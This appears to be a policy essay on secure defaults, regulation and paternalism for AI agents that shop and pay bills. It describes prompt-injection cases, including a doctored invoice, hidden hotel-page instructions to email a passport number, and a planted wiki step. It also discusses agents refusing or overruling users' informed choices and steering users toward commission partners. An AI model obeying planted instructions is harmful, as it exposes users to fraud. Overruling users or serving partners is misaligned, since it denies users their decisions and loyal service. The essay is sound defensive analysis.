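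The Act's reach over agents that run only in the cloud is also unclear. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, together with any remote processing that the product needs to work and the manufacturer is responsible for. An agent in a phone app should qualify, including the servers behind it, and so should a browser extension. An agent that people use only through a website probably falls outside the Act, because there is no product for the remote processing to support. A builder that offers the same agent in both forms could therefore owe secure defaults only to the customers who installed it.

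Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers many cloud providers, but it governs how a company protects its own systems rather than how it sets up a product for customers. The rules for AI browsers are clearer. The Cyber Resilience Act lists browsers as "important" products, and their makers may certify themselves only if they follow recognised standards or certification schemes.

Britain's binding rule is much narrower. Since April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has required makers of internet-connected consumer devices to either give each device a unique password that is not easily guessed or let the user choose one. The rule covers hardware such as cameras and smart speakers, so it does not apply to an agent sold as software.

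The UK published a voluntary code of practice for AI in January 2025, and it became the basis of a European technical standard. Under the code, developers and the organisations running AI systems should give a system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and should explain its limits and likely failures to users. A builder who gave an invoice agent authority to pay any account in the world would follow the code poorly but would not break the law.

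### What official guidance asks of each party

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a revised version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in the same month. Neither document is binding, and Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* places the Singapore framework among the country's best-practice guidelines.

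| Guidance | Builder | Deploying organisation | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC and partners | Provide "human control points throughout the agent workflow" | Limit privileges "to the minimum required" | No section addressed to users |
| IMDA | Disclose capabilities and data handling when deployers require it | "remain accountable for the decisions and actions of agents" | "double-check all information provided by the agent" |

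The two documents differ most in how they treat users. ASD's ACSC and its partners address developers, vendors and operators, while IMDA has a whole part on "end-user responsibility". IMDA suggests that users double-check everything, which brings back the problem of the shopper who has to investigate each shop from scratch. It also recommends telling users what the agent can do and giving them a person to contact when it malfunctions.

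A short passage from the six agencies, headed "Secure by default", recommends that agents "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios". In 2023 CISA put the burden of default settings on manufacturers. The new passage addresses both vendors and operators, which returns part of that responsibility to the customer.

A large company can probably cope with this guidance, but the owner of a microbusiness is both operator and user. Read literally, the guidance would require the owner to model threats, rehearse incident response and monitor the agent's "internal processes". It also advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out paying invoices. That advice is sensible for a defence contractor, but builders already sell agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks to people with no security staff.

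American standards for agents are mostly unfinished. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026 to promote industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov. In November it released *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit the damage (Hamin, 2026). The draft is meant for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern such systems, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Its shared vocabulary will help regulators write rules, but the catalogue does not require builders to turn on any security setting.

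*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also called in August for human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which means running an agent where it cannot affect other systems.

### Five settings for an agent

A rule that an agent must be "secure by default" is too vague to implement. For an agent that shops or makes payments, five settings would cover much of what the rule should mean.

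The first rule is that an agent starts without access to the user's logged-in accounts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers offer a "logged out" mode and that some connections let users grant access for one task only. An agent comparing shoe prices needs no account, so a planted review could do little beyond spoiling the comparison. The rule helps less when an agent handles invoices, because it needs the inbox and the payment account. Repeated requests for access would also irritate users whose agents do the same task every morning.

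Requiring confirmation before a payment to a new recipient deals with the invoice more directly. The check should compare account numbers, since a doctored invoice usually keeps the real supplier's name, and it has to run in the payment software, outside the model. IMDA says more generally that blocking a tool is more reliable than telling an agent not to use it. A persuasive email may change what the model tries to do, but it cannot change a rule enforced outside the model. If nobody is available to approve the payment, IMDA advises refusing it.

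Spending limits reduce the loss when other safeguards fail, if they cover the right payments. The hypothetical owner's limit was £1,000 per invoice, so a fraudster could send five invoices for £900 each. A monthly limit on all payments would stop that but also block legitimate bills. A low monthly limit for new accounts alone is better. In the earlier example, a £200 limit for new accounts would cut each user's expected loss from £1.80 to 40p a year, as long as attacks didn't become more frequent.

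Restricting which sites an agent can use is the setting most likely to stop it from buying from a fake shop. An agent limited to approved shops would never have paid a fake Russell & Bromley site, but it would not have bought from an honest new shop either. A milder default would let the agent read any site but make it ask before entering card details on one where the user had not shopped before. The request could show the web address's registration date, which would help a shopper more than a bare "Continue?".

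The remaining setting is a log of the agent's actions that the agent cannot change. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend running agents in an environment where they cannot write to the logs. CISA wants manufacturers to supply good logs at no extra charge. A log prevents nothing by itself, but without one the user may be unable to show a bank or a court that the agent went beyond its instructions.

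These settings work better in combination. The Frontier Model Forum describes what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can leak secrets to an attacker, so one proposal is to forbid agents from having all three. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages could then not send any. A strict version of the rule would make an invoice agent unworkable, because the agent must read strangers' documents and send money out. Limiting payments to known accounts keeps most of the benefit, for the same reason the Forum suggests limiting an email agent to approved recipients.

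### How three products are set

IMDA uses Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy as a case study. CodeBuddy can read files without asking, but it asks the user before it edits a file, runs a command on the computer, fetches something from the internet or trusts a newly connected outside tool.

Users can loosen these settings by changing the permission level for a whole project, for example to let the agent edit a prototype freely, or by approving an action once and letting the approval stand. Approval to edit files ends with the session, but approval of a command lasts permanently for that project or command. This seems backwards, since a command can do far more damage than an edit. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can exploit such stale permissions. Tencent addresses this with a monitor that asks for approval again when a familiar command looks suspicious, such as one that used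 to download documentation and now also writes an unexpected file.

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome works inside the user's own browser, so it can reach accounts the user is already logged in to. When Anthropic began testing it in August 2025, it asked users to grant access site by site, had the agent ask before taking high-risk actions, and blocked some categories of site, including financial services. The "Skip all approvals" mode now turns off the routine checks all at once, but the ban on purchases and the rule about permanent deletions still apply.

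OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 with a different mix of fixed limits and user choices. Its agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and no setting changed that. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, the agent paused unless the user was watching. Users could choose to run the agent logged out for a task. A strict default would have kept it logged out unless the user chose to give it access to their logged-in accounts.

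All three companies prevent users from changing a few protections and make the rest easy to change. They differ mainly in how much protection a user gives up with one decision. A CodeBuddy user can relax the rules for one command in one project, while a Claude in Chrome user who is tired of one kind of question can turn off nearly all questions with one switch. Regulators could reasonably ask for narrower switches and for permissions that expire. Whether users should be able to remove every protection is a question about paternalism.

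### Will people leave the protections on?

Secure defaults appear to have reduced break-ins to ordinary online accounts. In 2021 Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Google reported that account break-ins among those users fell by half. Microsoft reported in 2022 that business customers with its default security settings had 80 percent fewer compromises than its customers overall, and that most left the settings on. Both companies were describing their own products, and Microsoft's comparison may partly reflect differences between customers. Still, the defaults reached many people who had never turned the protection on when it was optional.

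CISA's comparison with seatbelts is less encouraging. American cars have had to include belts since 1968. Regulators tried a stronger default for 1974 models, which would not start until the people in front buckled up, but drivers hated it so much that Congress banned the requirement within about a year. In the early 1980s, only about one driver in seven wore a belt. Belt use rose mainly after states began to require it.

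Two-step verification interrupts people occasionally, whereas the 1974 car system interfered with every journey. An agent that asks before each payment would be more like the car system, while one that asks only about new accounts would be more like two-step verification. In the worked example, the second agent would raise a false alarm about once every four years per user. A regulator that wants people to keep a default should therefore limit how often it interrupts them. Claude Code's classifier can block an action without asking the user, which helps reduce interruptions.

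### Small builders and large rivals

CISA and its partners admit that secure development may raise costs. They argue that lower maintenance bills make up for this in the long run, but they give no figures. In the worked example, a £60,000 check was not worth its cost to a builder with fewer than about 42,000 users.

A secure default is often cheaper to build than a defence that has to recognise attacks. For example, to hold payments to new accounts, a builder mainly needs a list of accounts already paid. Small builders could also get these defaults from the platform they build on, so a two-person company would not have to write its own. The Cyber Resilience Act also makes some allowance for size by exempting small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

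A broader mandate can drive products off the market. Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of the apps that vanished may have been careless with data, which the law was meant to prevent. The GDPR also imposes many duties unrelated to default settings, so the finding is a better argument for a short list of rules than for having none.

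Large companies may welcome costs that their rivals cannot afford. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology companies and the market for those companies' services became 17 percent more concentrated, although the effect faded within the year. The danger is greater when a large company decides which agents are safe. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, partly on security grounds, over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Perplexity called this bullying. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, so it could gain from keeping a competitor out even if its security concern is real.

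Some agent developers run directories of vetted tools, which create a similar conflict. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users can often add tools from outside the directory and test them in a sandbox first. A public standard would go further if it required banks and shops to admit any agent that passed a published test. They could still refuse a dangerous agent, but they would have to name the test it failed. Who writes these standards matters because NIST prefers them to be industry-led, and the largest companies can send the most people to the meetings.

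### Checklists and changing attacks

Companies can satisfy a security rule without being secure. In September 2013 the American retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard. Within three months thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards from its systems. An agent builder could likewise satisfy a rule requiring human approval by adding a button that everyone presses without checking what they are approving.

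Regulators can answer this by testing how well approval steps work in practice rather than checking that they exist. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast answers may mean that they are approving without reading. The rejection rate would mislead in the invoice example, where only one alert in 157 was genuine, so even a perfectly attentive owner would reject fewer than 1 percent of the alerts. A better test would be to send forged invoices to volunteers and count how many are paid. Unlike a checklist, this would also show whether the alert's wording works.

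Attackers also adapt to whatever rule the regulator writes. For years, they commonly spread malware through macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022, a period that began with Microsoft's first announcements. Over the same months, their use of other file types that avoided the block rose by nearly 175 percent.

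The macro block closed only one route into the computer. A rule about planted text in emails would have the same weakness, since attackers could move to images or calendar invitations. Requiring confirmation before a payment to a new account is harder to get around, because it applies when the money leaves, however the deception arrived. Attackers could still take over a real supplier's account, or have the agent buy gift cards from an already trusted shop.

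The law can allow for such changes by setting the aim and leaving the details to technical standards, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. The standards then have to keep up. Hamin's draft is the third version of NIST's attack catalogue in under three years, and it adds a new index for attacks on agents. A builder that met a 2024 standard and did nothing more would have prepared for few of those attacks, so the duty has to include updating the defaults of agents already in use. When an agent runs on the builder's own servers, the builder can sometimes do this overnight for every customer by changing a setting.

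## When protecting the user becomes paternalism

A builder that can change every customer's settings overnight can also take decisions away from customers who want to make them. An agent that refuses to pay a suspicious shop may save its user £60, but it may also overrule an adult who knows the risk and wants the jacket anyway. Philosophers have long argued about when people may interfere with someone for that person's own good, and their distinctions help to separate these two cases.

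### What counts as paternalism

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant".

Mill did allow one kind of rescue. If a man starts to cross a bridge that officials have found to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this did not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the man alone can judge whether crossing is worth it, and others should warn him and let him go. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

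In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism more exactly as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because one believes it will do the person good. On this definition, an agent that holds payments to new accounts isn't paternalistic if the user asked for the hold. A builder that blocks a shop because a rival shop pays it commission is doing something worse than paternalism, but it isn't being paternalistic, since it isn't acting for the user's good.

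In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes with a choice only because it is uninformed or not voluntary, from hard paternalism, which interferes with an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. He accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism. He doubted that the soft kind was really paternalism, since it protects people from choices that aren't truly theirs. He also accepted brief interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary. He thought that the greater and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others should not interfere.

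Defaults complicate judgments about paternalism because someone has to choose them. In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the example of a cafeteria manager who notices that people take more of whatever comes first. Something has to come first, so the manager might as well make it the fruit. Thaler and Sunstein called this "libertarian paternalism" because customers can still choose cake. A builder likewise has to ship an agent with some default setting, and a protective one takes nothing away from users who can easily change it. An airline that pre-ticks an insurance box also relies on people accepting the default, but for its own profit.

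### The argument from voluntariness

The main argument for letting agents block deception starts from the idea that a deceived person's choice is not voluntary, at least with respect to what the person is mistaken about. A shopper on a copycat site wants to buy shoes, not to give money to a fraudster. Stopping the payment therefore serves what the shopper wants, just as the bystander in Mill's example serves the man he stops from crossing an unsafe bridge. That makes it soft paternalism at most, which even Mill and Feinberg could accept, and it doesn't require the builder to claim that it knows better than its users how they should live.

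For many attacks on agents, the builder doesn't even need this argument. When a fraudster puts a new account number on a supplier's invoice, the user has chosen to pay the supplier but has not chosen that account. An agent that ignores the planted instruction therefore doesn't interfere with any choice the user made. The same is true when an agent ignores a countdown timer on a page the user never sees. Making the agent harder to fool makes it more competent, and paternalism becomes an issue only when the user holds a belief or wish that the agent might override.

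The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism includes substituting one's own judgement for someone else's on a matter that is theirs to decide. On this view, an agent's refusal to pay can be paternalistic even when the user remains free to pay by hand. A refusal is a nuisance to someone who can open the shop's website, but close to a prohibition for someone with a disability who relies on the agent to use the web.

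Shiffrin also argues that a court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract because it does not want to assist exploitation, without judging that the victim chose badly. A builder could similarly justify refusing to send a payment by saying that it does not want to assist fraud, but only if it has good evidence that the payee is a fraudster.

### Where persuasion ends

Sellers are entitled to persuade. A seller who offers a discount that really does end tonight is pressuring buyers truthfully, while one who invents the deadline is lying. Tricks such as the pre-ticked box fall between the two, since they rely on people not noticing and need no false statement. Sunstein has called an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection, and the pre-ticked box is manipulative by that standard.

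An agent should not block everything that meets this standard, because much ordinary advertising meets it. Nor does every lie make a purchase involuntary. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission asks whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and whether it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. Suppose a shop falsely claims that 14 other people are looking at a pair of shoes the user has wanted for months. The lie probably doesn't change the user's decision. Blocking the sale would punish the user for the seller's dishonesty, when the agent could correct the claim in one sentence.

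### How sure the agent must be

Unlike Mill's bystander, who knows that the bridge is unsafe, an agent rarely knows that a shop is fake. The shop may have registered its web address three weeks ago, copied its photographs and asked for payment by bank transfer, but an honest shop run by someone in a hurry could do the same. As with the alerts about changed bank details, most warnings may be false even when the check is worth having.

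Different responses require different levels of certainty. Answering a question takes the user a few seconds, so modest suspicion is enough to ask one. A refusal needs more evidence, and telling the user's family needs even more, because nobody can take the news back.

British payment law has a version of Feinberg's brief interference. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days while it investigates. The bank must cover any interest or charges the delay causes the customer, so it has a reason not to delay payments lightly. A builder lacks that reason if its false alarms harm only its users.

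### When the user still wants to go ahead

If a user knows the relevant facts about a shop and still wants to pay, stopping them looks like hard paternalism. A warning counts as informing the user only if it is specific to that shop.

It is harder to protect people who hear a specific warning but don't believe it. Fraudsters often tell victims in advance that the bank will try to stop them, so the warning seems to confirm the fraudster's story. These victims have all the facts and are still deceived. But this reasoning is dangerous, because it lets an agent treat any disagreement as proof that the user has been fooled.

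Accepting a risk is different from denying it. A user who says "I know it may never arrive, but £60 is worth a try" has understood the warning and made a decision. A user who says "he would never lie to me" has not accepted the risk of fraud, because they don't think there is one. Respect for autonomy clearly requires the agent to defer to the first user. The case for deferring to the second is weaker, because their choice depends on a belief that may be false.

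### The case for leaving it to the user

Mill argued that people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who wants to protect them. A record collector may know that an odd-looking website belongs to the only dealer who stocks a certain label. Someone who overpays for a cake may be helping a neighbour's bakery. An agent sees the strange website or the high price but may have no way to learn why the user accepts it.

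People may also take risks with their own money. Adults can legally spend £60 on lottery tickets, at much worse odds than a doubtful shop offers. The comparison isn't perfect, because an honest lottery doesn't hide the odds, but it suggests that once the user knows the odds, the size of the risk alone gives the agent little reason to refuse.

Mill also argued that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. Someone whose agent filters every page gets little practice at spotting fake shops, and will be worse off when the agent makes a mistake. Most people could probably manage without knowing how to find pre-ticked boxes, much as many drivers have stopped reading maps. Losing control seems more serious than losing the skill. If an agent silently drops every option it classes as untrustworthy, the user can still choose freely, but only from a list somebody else drew up.

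*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes how assistants influence the information and opportunities that reach their users. It says agents should benefit users, respect their autonomy, show appropriate care and support their long-term flourishing. These aims can conflict. The paper also notes that an agent that asks the user too little risks serious mistakes, while one that asks too much loses the convenience people wanted. A short list of what the agent left out, and why, would give the user some control back without another interruption.

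### Blocked sellers, hidden commissions and private messages

Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when protecting one group means interfering with another, as when a government protects smokers by stopping companies from making cigarettes. An honest shop that an agent wrongly blocks is in the same position as the cigarette companies, except that its product is harmless.

Suppose agents visit a small shop 1,000 times a month, and 3 percent of the visits lead to a £50 order. If one builder's agents make half of those visits and start wrongly refusing to buy, the shop loses £750 a month and may not know why. Each user buys elsewhere and hardly notices, so neither the users nor the builder has much reason to correct the error. New shops suffer most, because a short history is a warning sign, and their established rivals gain.

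Google lets website owners request a review if its Safe Browsing service has marked their site as dangerous. Agent builders could offer a similar review, though explaining in detail why an agent flagged a site would also help fraudsters adapt. Asking the user whether to proceed is better for sellers than refusing, since a customer who recognises the shop can still buy from it.

Builders may also have mixed motives for warning users. A builder that earns commission from partner shops benefits when its agent warns users away from those shops' competitors. The agent may favor partners even if the builder didn't intend it to, for instance because partners share more data with the builder and so look safer. An auditor could check for this bias by comparing the agent's warning rates for partners and for other shops with similar complaint records.

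Protection also requires the agent to monitor the user. A check on bank details needs little data, but an agent that looks for romance fraud may have to read months of private messages. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the concern that AI tools with wide access will create new datasets about their users, share data on an unprecedented scale and store it beyond the user's reach. A user might reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of fraud to avoid this.

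### Five responses and five cases

An agent that notices something wrong has five main options. It can proceed with the user's task, proceed and report the problem to the user, ask before going further, refuse, or refuse and alert someone else. Proceeding means continuing the user's task without obeying the deceiver, so an agent that finds a planted instruction can ignore it and still finish the job.

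| Case | Best response | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction | Ignore it, proceed and report | Ask if it affects a payment or the task itself |
| A pre-ticked paid extra | Remove it, proceed and report | Ask if the user could not add it later |
| A false countdown timer | Ignore it and proceed | Report it if the seller's honesty matters |
| A doubtful seller, chosen after a warning | Proceed | Refuse if there is strong evidence of fraud |
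| Payments to a suspected romance fraudster | Ask | Refuse if the evidence is strong, and alert only a contact the user has named |

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels, and one hotel's page contains invisible instructions for agents to email the user's passport number. The agent can finish the comparison and mention the instructions without being paternalistic, and it should, because someone may have hacked the site and the user may be about to enter a card number there. In the doctored invoice case, the planted text concerns the payment itself, so the agent should hold the payment and ask the user.

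An agent booking a flight may find £14 of insurance already selected. The user asked only for a flight, so the agent should untick the box, book the flight and mention the insurance in its summary, in case the user wants to buy it. Asking about every extra beforehand would give the user back much of the chore they wanted to avoid. But if the agent isn't sure whether the user wants a refundable ticket, it should ask first, since it may be impossible to change the fare afterwards.

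Suppose a countdown timer on a shop's page shows that a price will rise in nine minutes. The agent can open the page in a fresh session, and if the timer restarts, the deadline is probably false and the agent can keep comparing prices. If it recommends that shop, it should mention the timer, because a seller that lies about deadlines may also lie about returns. Sometimes the agent can't check the deadline, and a user who wants to approve each purchase has to decide quickly. The agent should then report that the shop claims a deadline and that it could not confirm this. Writing "Hurry, only nine minutes left!" would pass the shop's manipulation on to a user who had not seen the timer.

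Suppose a user wants to buy a discontinued jacket for £60. The agent warns that the shop's web address is three weeks old and that its photographs come from another site. The user accepts that the jacket may never arrive and tells the agent to buy it. The agent should do so, because refusing would be hard paternalism. It should preferably use a credit card, which gives the user a claim if nothing arrives, and keep a record of the warning, which could matter in a dispute over who bears the loss. If the brand had confirmed that the site was fake, the builder could decline to assist the fraud, but it should explain the refusal and not pretend that the page had failed to load.

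In a romance fraud, a user might tell an agent to send £400 a month to someone they have met only online, who has cancelled three visits, each time because of an emergency. The agent should set out those facts and suggest a way to check them. A video call is weaker proof than it used to be because AI can now imitate people on video, as Gabriel and colleagues warn. Searching for other uses of the person's photographs may reveal more.

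If the evidence remains ambiguous, the agent should follow the user's decision, because a real partner in difficulty can look much like a fraudster. It could suggest a monthly limit. If other victims have reported the same account, the agent should refuse to make more payments. The user is then mistaken about who is receiving the money, and the fraudster is also harming other people, so refusing is justified under Mill's own principle.

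Alerting someone else is much riskier. A message to the user's family could reveal a relationship the user had good reason to hide, such as a gay relationship hidden from hostile parents. The relative who receives the message might also be the person exploiting the user. American brokerages have a better arrangement. FINRA, the industry's regulator, requires them to make reasonable efforts to have customers name a trusted contact, whom the firm can call if it suspects exploitation. Brokerages can also temporarily hold withdrawals by customers aged 65 or over. An agent could invite users to name a contact during setup. Since the user would have consented to the alert, it would not be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition.

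### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explained that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Model Spec now centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

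Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the spec now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk. The chain of command, which ranks whose instructions the model should follow, is fundamentally unchanged. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) gave web pages and tool outputs no authority over the model unless someone with authority delegated it. In one example, a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search their email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should summarise the article and ask whether the user meant for it to act on the request. In another, a user tells the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. The model should again ask before changing anything.

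OpenAI's view of autonomy is close to Mill's. The new version, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions at a very broad level.

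The 2025 version also required the model never to exceed the scope agreed with the user, even when doing so seemed to be in the user's interest. For example, an agent authorized to spend $4,000 on a business trip could not spend $4,100 to get a safer hotel without asking. The 2025 version also barred models from acting as whistleblowers or vigilantes. OpenAI said its human reviewers might refer a case to the police if there was an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. An agent that followed these rules would not contact a user's sister about a romance fraudster.

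Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than commands. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Claude should also consider users' long-term flourishing and avoid encouraging reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. It may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but for now it should rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, because Anthropic does not yet trust its judgement enough.

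The documents differ most in method. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as an attempt to shape character and virtue. He thinks the latest revision has widened the gap. The difference could matter when a model decides whether to refuse a request. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models never to refuse unless the chain of command required it. Claude has more room to decline using its own judgement.

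In the hotel, insurance and jacket cases, the two approaches would probably lead to the same result. They might differ in the romance fraud case. A model following OpenAI's document would warn the user and then probably make the payment, unless a rule against assisting crime applied. A model following Anthropic's might refuse sooner. Rules make an agent's behaviour easier to predict, which helps users decide how much to delegate. Judgement may do better in cases that no rule covers, but it also gives the model more opportunities to be paternalistic.

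The new Model Spec also has a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. A model that remembers a user's recent bereavement has a reason to word a warning about romance fraud carefully, but it would go too far by treating every new friend of that user as a suspect.

Models don't always behave as these documents intend. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Builders therefore add controls outside the model. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users of dots, the company's always-on agents, decide what the agents may do on their own and can write custom rules, and a separate check runs before the agents act. Rules that users write for themselves largely avoid paternalism, as long as users can also change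 them.

### A duty of loyalty

Some scholars want to borrow the duty of loyalty from the law on human agents, such as brokers and buyers who act for a client. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that this duty requires an agent to act for the client's benefit. If a client sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent can't bill the full $10,000 and keep the difference. Because of this duty, clients don't have to list every way an agent might cheat them.

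Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai therefore argue that loyalty is different from alignment as developers usually understand it, because a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless can still serve the company that deploys it at the user's expense. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) suggests that consumers have similar doubts, though banks have their own reasons to publicise them.

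Loyalty doesn't require an agent to overrule its client. Under American law, a human agent must generally follow the client's lawful instructions and pass on facts the client would want to know. That supports having an AI agent warn a user that a shop looks doubtful, then buy the jacket as instructed. A trustee who manages money for someone else has more independence, and may have to turn down a beneficiary's foolish request. Anyone who proposes a duty of loyalty for AI agents should specify which role they mean. For shopping and paying bills, the ordinary agent is the better model, since users expect to give the orders.

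The duty would demand more than the Model Spec in one respect. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told its models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI or push users towards paid plans. But it ranked developers who build on its models above users, and in one example a shop's assistant steers customers towards the shop's own products. That is acceptable when customers can see whose assistant it is, but disloyal if they believe the agent is working for them. OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict users too much will lose business. But customers can only punish what they can see, as in Shavell's example of the restaurant kitchen, and the person who paid $450 never saw the $425 offer.

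Anthropic's constitution lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against users' basic interests. It isn't obvious that an extra $25 would affect those interests.

The duty would have to fall on a company, most naturally the builder. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a similar duty for companies that hold large amounts of personal data, calling them "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company can't easily be loyal to its users if it profits from acting against their interests, because it also has duties to its shareholders. Their objection is stronger for a free agent funded by sellers' commissions than for one that users pay for.

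American law lets a human agent take a commission from the other side if the client agrees after learning the relevant facts. A builder might try to get that agreement through its terms of use, which hardly anyone reads. A duty of loyalty would do little for users unless it required the builder to disclose the commission at the time of purchase and show any cheaper offer on the same screen.

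## How responsibility shifts as agents act more independently

Showing a cheaper offer on the same screen only helps a user who is looking at the screen. Some agents show their users every page, and others report back after spending the money. An agent's autonomy level is how much it does without the user's approval or attention. The higher the level, the less the user can notice or stop, which affects how much of a loss they can fairly be asked to bear.

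### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels and name each after the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user answers the agent's questions and comments on its plans, but the agent leads.
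4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read a log of what the agent does and shut it off, but nothing else.

The names can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets this scale beside an older one by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" is the AI's role at level two. A contract that refers to a "consultant-level" agent should therefore specify which scale applies.

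Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the builder's design decision, separate from capability, which is how well the agent does its tasks. A very capable agent that has to ask before every click has low autonomy, and a simple program that pays the rent each month unattended has high autonomy. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent's tools let it do. The level of autonomy alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, since an agent that can pay only three known suppliers could run alone for months without exposing its owner to much risk.

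If autonomy is a design decision, a builder can't excuse an agent's lack of supervision as the inevitable result of a better model. But many builders leave part of that decision to the user. Claude in Chrome, for example, moves much closer to level 5 when someone turns on "Skip all approvals". The level of autonomy can therefore vary between sessions of the same product, and a court would need to know who chose it.

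### One trip at five levels

Suppose a user wants flights and a hotel in Lisbon for under £600. The flights cost £310 and the hotel £230. On the payment page, the booking site adds a £39 "travel care" fee through a pre-ticked box and explains it in small print. The total is £579, so a £600 spending limit would not block the fee.

| User's role | What happens | Who could notice the fee | Who could stop it |
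|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user clicks through the site and the agent fills in names | The user, and the agent if it is reading the page | The user, who presses "Pay" |
| Collaborator | The user picks the hotel and the agent handles the checkout | The agent, and the user if watching | Either of them |
| Consultant | The agent asks about flight times, then books | The agent, and the user only if it itemises the price | The agent, or the user by pausing it in time |
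| Approver | The agent asks, "Pay £579 for flights and hotel?" | The agent, and the user only if the request lists the fee | Either, but the user has no apparent reason to refuse |
| Observer | The agent books the trip and logs it | The agent, and the user afterwards | The agent, or the user by shutting it off in time |

The site remains the cheapest cost avoider at every level because it could remove the fee. Between the builder and the user, the biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3, when the user stops seeing the payment page. The approver at level 4 keeps a veto but may lack the information to use it well. The builder can fix much of this by having the agent list the £39 separately and mention that the site had preselected it. Two level 4 agents can therefore leave their users in very different positions.

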